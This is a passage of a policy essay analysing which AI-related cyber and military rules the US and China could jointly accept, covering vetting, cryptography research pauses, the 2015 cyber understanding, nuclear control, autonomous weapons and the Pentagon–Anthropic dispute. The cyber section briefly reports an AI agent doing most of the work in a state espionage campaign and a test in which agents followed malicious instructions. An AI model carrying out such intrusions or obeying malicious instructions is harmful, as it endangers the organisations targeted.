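The United States and China both have forces that break into foreign networks, and neither has renounced the practice. This makes it harder to separate the refusals of cyber work that both states would want from those that would limit their own militaries. The separation is easier for weapons work, because treaties already ban some of the weapons an army might want.

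It is also hard to tell the purpose of cyber work from the work itself. A bank's own testers, a criminal, a spy and a military unit all have to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, get in and reach the machines they are targeting. They differ mainly in what they do next. If a model refuses to look for flaws, it can't help the bank's testers either, but if it refuses only the last step, it has already given an attacker most of what he needed.

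Attack and defence will probably remain hard to separate as models improve. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), signatories of an industry letter in August 2026 predicted that AI cyberattacks would become more frequent and more complicated, but said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

### Trusted customers

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted customers more cyber help. The company applied the same idea to a whole model in September 2026, when it announced that Astra had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but initially limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

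Refusing to help unvetted customers break into systems they don't own is a common-interest property, like the identity checks behind Daybreak. The two states would find it much harder to agree on which customers to trust. An American developer can vet an American power company fairly easily but can hardly vet a Chinese one at all. Chinese defenders might not want the help either. Xiao notes that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally. It would be simpler for developers in each country to vet their own domestic customers to a similar standard.

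That arrangement works only if developers in both countries refuse. CNAS argues that Chinese models can already contribute meaningfully to offensive operations, and cites a US government test in which agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The test dates from September 2025, so it is a poor guide to current models, but a gap that large would encourage the "safety arbitrage" Chan warned about.

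### Spies on a commercial service

Vetting must also deal with customers who work for a foreign government. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its coding tool, Claude Code, and spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying victims. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with "high confidence", to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations worldwide and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human involvement.

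The attribution is one company's judgement about its own customers. If it is right, the group's choice of an American service suggests that a refusal by an American model could still hinder a Chinese intelligence service at that time. Such a refusal is presumably less of a hindrance now that Chinese models have improved.

Washington would like American models to help American spies and refuse Chinese ones, and Beijing would like Chinese models to do the reverse. Each government can press its own companies for this without any negotiation. Such a one-sided refusal can't be a common-interest property, while refusing both sides' spies would constrain each state's own advantage.

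The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Breaking into a government agency is ordinary espionage, which the United States practises too. But hackers who break into a chemical manufacturer could be looking for military secrets or stealing for a Chinese competitor, and the type of target doesn't show which. American diplomats have cared a great deal about that difference.

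### Codebreaking and the NSA's request

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps protect the American government's secrets. A weakness in widely used encryption helps codebreakers only until someone fixes it, and fixing it protects both American and foreign networks. American agencies have a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for their own use.

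Keeping a software flaw secret for use in attacks can go badly. In 2017 unknown hackers published a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. By most accounts, the tool came from the NSA. Within weeks, other attackers had built it into WannaCry, a program that locked computers for ransom and disrupted British hospitals. The United States later blamed North Korea for the attack.

In 2026, AI companies presented the NSA with a larger version of this choice. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the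 work.

On December 2 the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers (Otto, 2026). Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had reported them to the government and saw no immediate threat to the public.

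The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models, including internal ones, don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published improved attacks on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

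The joint statement endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and it did not announce a pause. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had paused. But Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that, according to Reuters' sources, all three had done so at the NSA's request and Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The same sources said the agency was also considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users can find, and a first look at any significant discovery. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

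These measures have different effects on a rival, so they need separate answers:

- **Refusing to help the public attack encryption** is a common-interest property. Criminals could use such an attack against banks in either country, and the refusal takes nothing from the codebreakers, who can use a separate model.
- **Moving to stronger encryption** is something each state wants for itself but not for its rival. An American codebreaker would be happy for Beijing to take its time. The NSA warned everyone anyway, which suggests that it put the safety of American networks above some future intelligence.
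- **A first look for the intelligence service** serves the state's own advantage, because the agency gains time to repair a weakness or exploit it. China has a similar rule for software. Since September 2021 it has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Neither state would extend this privilege to the other.
- **Pausing the research** is a constraint on own advantage if it covers government codebreakers. If it covers only companies, a country that pauses alone may lose ground.

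One of Reuters' sources put Anthropic's delay from the pause at nearly two months and said some estimates have Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Two months would be about two thirds of that lead, although the pause affects only one line of research, not the models as a whole. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. A joint pause would address his objection in principle, but neither government could check whether the other's codebreakers had stopped.

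### The 2015 promise on trade secrets

The two countries have once agreed to limit what their own hackers do. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, he and President Obama announced an understanding on cyber theft. The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) sets out its terms:

- Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, in order to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.
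- Each would respond promptly to the other's requests for information and help concerning malicious cyber activity, and would cooperate with investigations as far as its laws allowed.
- Both would work on norms for how states behave in cyberspace, and would set up a group of senior experts to discuss them.
- Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well each side had answered the other's requests, with a hotline for problems that arose along the way.

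China's Ministry of State Security and members of the US intelligence community were to take part in the ministerial talks. By contrast, trade negotiators opened the 2026 AI dialogue.

The ban depended on intent. A Chinese agency would break the promise by stealing an aircraft design to help a Chinese manufacturer win customers, but not by stealing it to help the air force shoot the aircraft down. The understanding also did not cover spying on governments. A few months earlier, the United States had disclosed the theft of personnel records on more than 21 million people from a federal agency, and officials attributed the theft to China. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that America would not have hesitated to do the same.

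According to The American Presidency Project, Obama said when he announced the deal that the United States did not engage in economic espionage for commercial gain. By that account, the United States gave up nothing by promising to refrain from it. Suppose the theft was worth 3 to China and did 4 of harm to the United States. The American promise was worth 0 to China, so China would lose 3 by complying and needed some other reason to agree. American sanctions were the obvious candidate. In the weeks before the visit, the press had reported that the administration was preparing them, and Obama publicly warned of measures that would put significant strain on the relationship.

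### How far the intrusions fell

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn*, the best-known evidence on what followed. The report covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. It counts 262 successful intrusions since early 2013, of which 182 hit networks in the United States and 80 hit networks in 25 other countries.

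The number of intrusions per month fell steeply. *The Washington Post*, quoted in China Digital Times (2016), reported more than 60 in February 2013. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. In *U.S. Attribution of China’s Cyber-Theft Aids Xi’s Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, Goldsmith (2016) reads FireEye's chart as showing 60 to 70 a month in 2014 and fewer than 10 a month since autumn 2015.

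FireEye's chart must count an intrusion again in every month that it stayed active, because five months at 60 would come to 300, more than FireEye's total. Part of the fall could therefore reflect victims finding and expelling hackers who had been inside for years. FireEye also counted only the intrusions that its own products and investigators detected. It concluded that the remaining hackers had become more focused and calculated, so some who seemed to have stopped may just have been hiding better.

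The count also doesn't show whether China kept its promise, because it includes every kind of intrusion, and FireEye often couldn't tell whether hackers wanted something, such as navigation technology, for military or commercial ends. That June, security executives and government advisers nonetheless told Reuters that Beijing appeared to be keeping its pledge, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

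### Why they fell

The understanding can't have caused most of the decline, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. FireEye did see a further drop just before Xi's visit, and Beijing may have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

American pressure fits the timing of the decline better. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army with commercial espionage, the first such charges against a foreign government's personnel. MIT Technology Review reported that John Carlin, who oversaw the department's work against economic espionage, later pointed to that case when discussing the decline.

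But Xi was reorganising the army's cyber units in the same period and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends. A FireEye manager told FCW that the upheaval might have caused an "administrative lull". Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had been sceptical of the deal, thinks the reforms were the main cause and that American exposure of the hacking helped them along. On this view, the indictments mattered more for showing Xi what some of his own officers were doing than as a threat.

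*The New York Times*, quoted by China Digital Times, reported that American intelligence officials had some evidence that the Chinese army was stealing less for state-owned companies, but that much of the hacking had moved to China's intelligence agencies. Those agencies could argue that they were after national security secrets, which is often hard to dispute when the target is the design of a satellite or a ship.

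No one can separate these causes with the available data, but Goldsmith's explanation matters for the unilateral question. If officers were selling stolen designs on the side, Xi wanted them to stop regardless of what the United States did. The promise then limited parts of the Chinese state in a way its leader already wanted. Such a rule may be much easier to keep than an outsider would guess from the value of what the hackers stole.

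### Later American charges

In the view of U.S. officials, the improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. That December the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with working with the Ministry of State Security in a campaign that began around 2006 and reached more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the conduct violated China's 2015 commitment. China rejected the charges. The 2020 indictment of Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi described more thefts of the same kind.

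By late 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, and Washington had imposed large tariffs on Chinese goods. If fear of economic punishment had kept China to its promise, that fear was now much weaker. The agreement also had no inspectors and no agreed way to establish a hacker's intent, so the two governments could only exchange accusations and denials.

The 2015 understanding is decent evidence that rivals can accept a rule that exempts espionage for national security, but much weaker evidence that such a rule changes behaviour for long. AI probably makes lasting compliance harder, since a group that can attack thirty organisations with little human labour can do a lot before anyone accuses it.

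### Attacks on critical infrastructure

A cyber rule can also be narrowed by target. In July 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. Obama and Xi welcomed the experts' report in the understanding they reached two months later.

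The norm is addressed to states, so exempting their armed forces and intelligence services would leave almost nothing of it. Yet in peacetime each state would probably follow it even if its rivals did not. Blacking out a rival's cities would risk a war, and a government that doesn't want one gives up little by promising not to do it. This changes in wartime, because a power station that supplies an air base can be a lawful target, and the norm's reference to international law could allow an attack on it.

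Preparing for an attack is the hard case, because the norm bars damaging a network but not entering it, and a military that wants to cut the power on the first day of a war has to enter the network long beforehand. American officials said after the 2015 summit that they had found malicious software in power grids and mobile phone networks, and could not tell whether it was meant to collect information or to shut the systems down. In February 2024 American agencies accused a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon of hiding in energy, water, transport and communications networks to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied the accusation. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the United States was placing code in Russia's power grid.

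A ban on entering networks would protect the public much better than a ban on damaging them, but it would take away an option that both militaries seem to want. AI may make a compromise possible, in which two states keep their access but agree not to use autonomous agents there. An agent waiting inside a power network could cause a blackout by mistake, as the accidents of 2026 suggest, and the victim would have every reason to think it was deliberate. The states would lose some speed and scale without agents, but each would want its own commanders to control these operations anyway.

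### What could go on a negative list

Xiao suggested in September 2026 that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. Xiao puts both ideas under misuse by non-state actors, which is diplomatically convenient because a list that covers only criminals limits neither army. But states also carry out most of the activities that would belong on such a list, so a list that covered those activities regardless of who carries them out would be a mixed property.

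The table sorts some possible entries by what a state would give up if the list bound its own forces too.

| Activity | What a state would give up | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Helping unvetted customers attack systems they don't own | Nothing, unless it relies on freelance hackers | Common-interest |
| Helping the public find new attacks on widely used encryption | Nothing | Common-interest |
| Disabling hospitals | Almost nothing, since the laws of war already protect them | Common-interest |
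| Damaging power or water supplies | Little in peacetime, a military option in war | Depends on whether there is a war |
| Hiding in power or water networks in case of war | A military option | Constraint |
| Stealing trade secrets to help companies | Nothing for the United States, by its own account; something for China | Depends on the purpose and the state |
| Entering networks that control nuclear weapons | Little, unless it hopes to disarm its enemy | Disputed |
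| Spying on foreign governments and armies | One of the main uses of cyber forces | Constraint |

Nuclear control networks are a disputed entry. An intrusion could look like the start of a first strike, so most strategists would want both sides to stay out, but some would value the chance to stop an enemy's launch. Survivable Soviet missiles were once disputed for the same reason.

A model can apply a rule about targets more easily than a rule about purposes. It can often recognise a water plant's control software during a task, but it can't tell from the contents of a stolen file whether the file is meant for the military or a company. Developers could therefore train models to refuse work against hospitals or water plants, but a ban on commercial theft has to rely on a government's promise about its own agencies.

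Listing off-limits targets also has drawbacks. A government that named individual facilities would reveal to its enemies which ones it most wanted to protect, so broad categories would be safer. Officials may worry that attacks on anything left off the list would seem permitted. A cyber command can run a model without refusals, so its compliance with even a target rule depends on orders from its superiors.

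## Human control over military decisions and weapons

A rule that keeps humans in charge of military decisions applies only to armed forces, so exempting them would leave nothing of the rule. By the exemption question alone, it looks like a limit on the military. Yet the United States and China have endorsed such a rule for nuclear weapons, and by the American account they endorsed a wider one in November 2026. They have been much less willing to accept rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The main difference is that no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, while many commanders want drones that can fight without a radio link.

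### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese text, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, is almost the same but has "stressed" in place of "affirmed". Neither text defines human control or provides for inspection.

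The American readout adds that both leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout leaves this out, although China had used nearly the same words in a 2021 position paper. Beijing may have been more willing to give that advice than to record it as a joint commitment.

The sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them. A state could comply and still have AI interpret satellite data, judge whether an attack is under way and draw up the leader's options. A human would still make the decision, but perhaps on bad information. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite warning of American missiles, partly because it showed only five and he expected a real first strike to be far larger. An officer who saw only an AI system's conclusion might have no such reason to doubt it.

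### Would either state let a machine decide?

Before the Lima agreement, the United States had already made commitments on human control over nuclear weapons that did not depend on China. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A month before Lima, a national security memorandum barred the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) noted that the Lima agreement did not come from a fear that either country was about to hand over control.

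China publishes much less about its procedures. But the Communist Party closely guards its control of the army, and Xi seems very unlikely to give software the launch authority he wouldn't give a general. One expert told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

China still took months to agree. GZERO Media links the delay to China's reluctance to discuss nuclear arms at all, which is understandable for a country with a much smaller arsenal than America's. So a government can resist a rule that wouldn't weaken its forces if it dislikes the negotiation that might follow.

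There is a military case for automating nuclear retaliation, because a leader who fears being killed in a surprise attack may want retaliation to happen without him. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose, but by most accounts it left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. In 2019 two American defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster missiles were leaving presidents too little time to respond and that the United States should consider an automated response. Their proposal didn't become policy. If warning times keep shrinking, though, more officials may find it attractive, and keeping the promise of human control would then begin to mean giving up a military advantage.

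For now, human control over nuclear use is in both states' interest, since a mistaken launch by either could kill millions of people in both. It takes no option away from a leader, just as the locks on nuclear weapons that Washington shared with Moscow took none away.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Bessent described the new understanding on CNBC on November 20, 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne quotes him making two different claims. He first said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". SI is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

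If humans must take part in every military decision, a drone can't choose which truck to hit. But if they must take part only in launching a major operation, a general can send 1,000 drones into an area and let them choose every target. The second rule would permit most of what either army might want from autonomous weapons. Bessent used that version when explaining why the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and the claim is convincing only for that version.

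A president gains little by letting software start a war. He would lose control over his most important decision, and he would take the blame if the software were wrong. Either state would presumably leave this decision to humans whatever the other did. So Bessent is probably right that a promise about launching major operations would hold even as the states compete to build better AI. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, and he saw no conflict between that and the promise.

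Defence against a sudden attack is harder to fit into this rule. Some warships already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. If a country had to shoot down several hundred missiles within minutes, its leader might have to authorise the system beforehand. It isn't clear whether authorising it in advance would count as human involvement, or whether a large automatic defence would count as a major operation.

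The public record doesn't settle these questions. The Reuters report relies on Bessent's spoken remarks and cites no written text. Xinhua's account of the meeting says Xi called for human control of AI, but it doesn't mention military decisions or an agreement about them. More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

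The lack of detail matters less for a promise that both states would keep anyway, but it makes the promise much less reassuring. If a Chinese commander saw American drones attack without an obvious order, neither he nor Washington could cite a clear rule to show whether the United States had kept its promise.

### Speed, numbers and jamming

Autonomous weapons are different because human control can make an army lose a battle. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and usually a pilot of its own. A drone that finds its target by itself needs neither once it is in the air. Ukraine and Russia have both worked on such drones because each jams the other's signals heavily.

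If 1,000 drones each find a target within ten minutes, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each target, the checks take 500 minutes of human work. Fifty trained operators could finish in time if every communication link held. An army could probably afford the operators, but it couldn't guarantee the links, which would be least reliable where jamming was heaviest.

Numbers matter particularly in a war over Taiwan, where China would fight close to its own factories and bases. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Its stated purpose was to counter China's advantage in numbers. Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve every strike. Under a directive from the same year, commanders and operators should be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department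 decides what is appropriate.

A rule that a person must approve each strike limits each state's own military advantage. Two rival states could still agree to it if each fears the other's autonomous weapons more than it values its own. A country that relies on drones to defend or seize an island may well value its own more, and would then be worse off under the agreement even if both sides kept it.

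Cheating would also be easy. Whether a drone waits for approval before attacking depends on its software, which an army could replace the night before a war. An inspector who examined every drone in a warehouse would therefore learn little about how they would behave in battle. Jervis's advice to inspect and proceed in small steps is hard to apply to weapons that a state can change so quickly.

Campaigners have good arguments for limiting autonomous weapons even at some military disadvantage. The UN resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025 warned of an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of such weapons to non-state actors, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The United States and China share some of these worries. Two fleets of autonomous drones in the Taiwan Strait could react to each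 other faster than either side's officers could follow, and start a battle that neither government wanted. But each government can reduce this danger without giving up autonomous weapons, for instance by keeping the ability to recall its drones and by keeping them away from the other side's ships in peacetime.

### China's narrow definition

China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons for years, but its definition covers very few of them. In a working paper of 2018, it listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

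- It is lethal.
- It has no human intervention or control during the whole process of carrying out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It can learn by itself and expand its abilities beyond what humans expect.

The ban would cover only weapons that have all five characteristics, so an army could avoid it by adding a recall command or by programming a drone to attack only tanks. In April 2018 the Chinese delegation also said it wanted to ban the use of these weapons but not their development.

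A second Chinese paper, from 2022, called weapons with these five characteristics "unacceptable". Weapons it called "acceptable" can be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control, people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the laws of war. States would regulate these weapons but could keep them.

By contrast, most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control or that target people, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). They would also regulate all other autonomous weapons to require such control. An autonomous drone that attacks soldiers but obeys a recall order could be acceptable to China, but the ban on targeting people would make it illegal.

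The Chinese definition separates the two kinds of property quite well, though China may have chosen it to support a ban without giving anything up. No competent general wants a weapon that he can't stop and that attacks regardless of the target, so a state would keep its forces from using one whatever its rival did. The ban would have some value if a government in a desperate war were tempted to release such a weapon anyway, but it would not restrict the autonomous weapons that armies are buying.

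China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls on countries, especially major ones, to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage" through AI, and warns that doing so would damage trust and strategic stability. Read literally, the request is less demanding than it sounds, because it leaves a state free to seek a large advantage that isn't absolute. It also restricts the stronger side more, and in 2021 American officials could reasonably assume that it was aimed at them. China's armed forces were meanwhile preparing for what they call "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI plays a central part, and Beijing did not offer to stop if Washington refused.

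### The votes in New York

Each autumn the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee votes on draft resolutions, and then the full Assembly votes on them. The resolutions on AI are not binding, but they force governments to take a public position.

The UN General Assembly adopted its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons on December 1 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained. A year earlier, Russia and China had taken the same positions, but the United States had voted in favour. The count in the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* suggests that support for a later resolution was about as broad.

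The vote on AI in nuclear command was more surprising. The Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to call for human control and oversight until countries eliminate nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, but China did not. The United States, Britain and France had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, so they are unlikely to have opposed the basic idea.

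The resolution's scope may partly explain this. It covered AI in nuclear command, control and communication systems, which handle much more than the order to fire. A military might want AI to route messages or sort warning data, and object to a demand that outsiders could apply to those uses too. Nuclear-armed states also tend to oppose resolutions that tie a limited safeguard to complete disarmament.

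American policy had changed too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes a broader resolution on military AI, which the committee approved in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5. The United States opposed it after supporting the previous year's version. In between, Trump had replaced Biden, and his administration distrusts global rules on AI in general. That was a larger change than any rise in the value of autonomous drones over those twelve months. A UN vote is therefore weak evidence of what a country's armed forces would be willing to give up.

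### The meetings in A Coruña and Geneva

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has also lost support from the major powers. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the final document at the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither signed the declaration at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed it, and Russia was not among the signatories.

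The A Coruña declaration set out 20 modest principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. A state would want most of these for its own forces, because an army is the first to suffer when its weapons are badly tested or nobody knows who is in charge of them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, nonetheless described governments as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, wanting responsible limits but not wanting to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. That description fits a ban on autonomous attacks well, but it fits weapons testing much less well unless the tests take so long that a rival pulls ahead.

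The most important talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers. In September 2026 its 128 member states agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This was a first step towards negotiating a treaty. Before the review conference in November, Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed starting negotiations. Secretary-General António Guterres asked the delegates for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

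Russia delayed the conference's opening on November 16 with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference ended early on November 21 with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, which leaves open whether any future rules will be binding.

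The convention decides by consensus, so one country can block an agreement that all the others want. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia in particular for obstruction, and says that both Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing these weapons. Neither news report names China among the opponents. This is consistent with China's definition, which would let it accept a treaty while giving up little, but China may also have seen no need to object while Russia was objecting.

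| Vote or meeting | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly on autonomous weapons, 2024 | For | Abstained | Against |
| General Assembly on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| General Assembly on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Not among the nine against | Against |
| Summit on responsible military AI, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |
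| Binding rules at the Geneva review conference, November 2026 | Opposed | Not named among the opponents | Opposed |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Defense Department objected to limits that Anthropic, one of its suppliers, had set on military use of its AI. Anthropic held one of the department's 2025 AI contracts, and the military was using its Claude models on classified networks for work such as intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. But the company did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The department told Anthropic to drop both limits by February 27.

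Amodei refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He accepted that the government, not a company, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. His argument about weapons was mostly about reliability. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models were not reliable enough to control them and could endanger soldiers and civilians. He had offered to work with the department to improve reliability. On surveillance, he argued that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law did not yet adequately address this.

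The department answered that it had no interest in either use. Its spokesman said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operated without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do. Officials worried that a supplier's rule might hinder the military in an emergency. One gave the example of a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and claimed that Amodei had suggested the military could call the company to work something out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

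The department had a reasonable objection to the restriction. A commander can't negotiate with a software company while missiles are in the air, and voters can't remove the company's chief executive if they dislike its rules. But a supplier that knows its product is unreliable has good reason to say so, and the department wanted the restriction removed before anyone had made the product reliable.

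On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to provide its models. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

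Anthropic sued in March, and two courts reached different interim results. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. But the department had also designated the company under a second law, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation before the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 that court declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's need to obtain AI during a war without judges managing the process than to the financial harm to one company. Together, the orders let Anthropic keep working with other federal agencies but left it shut out of Pentagon contracts. Neither was a final ruling on whether the government had acted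 lawfully.

Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide the Pentagon with frontier models for classified work. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract allowed all lawful purposes and tied these limits largely to existing laws and Pentagon policies, which the government can change. OpenAI kept its models on its own cloud service, where it could run its own safeguards.

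The department accepted limits from OpenAI that looked much like the ones it had refused from Anthropic, so it seems to have cared at least as much about who set the limits as about what they were. This fits with the same administration's announcement in November of an understanding with China about human involvement in military decisions. The administration had made that promise itself, in terms loose enough that it could decide what they meant.

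The limits on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of Americans also affect a rival differently. A permanent ban on autonomous weapons would limit America's military advantage, because China would gain if American forces had to give up a weapon that worked. Waiting until the weapons are reliable is closer to accident prevention, which an army should want for itself, although a rival that waited less might get ahead. A ban on surveillance of Americans protects citizens from their own government. It takes away nothing the armed forces could use against China, so China has little reason to care about it, and it has no natural place in a negotiation between the two states.

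## Splitting a mixed rule and exempting the state

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" was in effect a request for an exemption, a clause that leaves the armed forces, the intelligence services or national security work outside a rule. Many treaties and laws contain such clauses. Negotiators can use them to split a mixed property, so that both states accept the part that protects them from criminals and accidents without the part that would bind their own forces. But an exemption can make a rule nearly worthless if most of the danger comes from the exempted forces.

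### Four ways to divide a rule

Take a rule that no AI system may break into a computer network without the owner's permission. It would restrain criminals and cyber commands alike. Negotiators could narrow it in any of these ways:

- By user: it binds private people and companies, and leaves out anyone acting for a state.
- By purpose: it binds everyone, except when the aim is national security or defence.
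- By system: it binds civilian AI systems, and leaves out those that belong to the armed forces or intelligence services.
- By place: it binds every system in the data centres that the two states have put on a list.

These versions can treat the same break-in differently.

| Who breaks in, and with what | By user | By purpose | By system | By place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intelligence officer on duty, with a commercial model in a listed data centre | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
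| A volunteer who attacks an enemy army unasked, with the same commercial model | Covered | Arguably exempt | Covered | Covered |
| An intelligence officer on duty, with the service's own model in a listed data centre | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| An officer who robs a bank, with the service's own model in an unlisted data centre | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |

Splitting the rule by user or purpose gives an intelligence service more freedom, because it can keep using commercial models. Splitting it by system or place is easier to check, because locating a building is easier for an inspector than determining a user's motive.

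### Exempting people who act for the state

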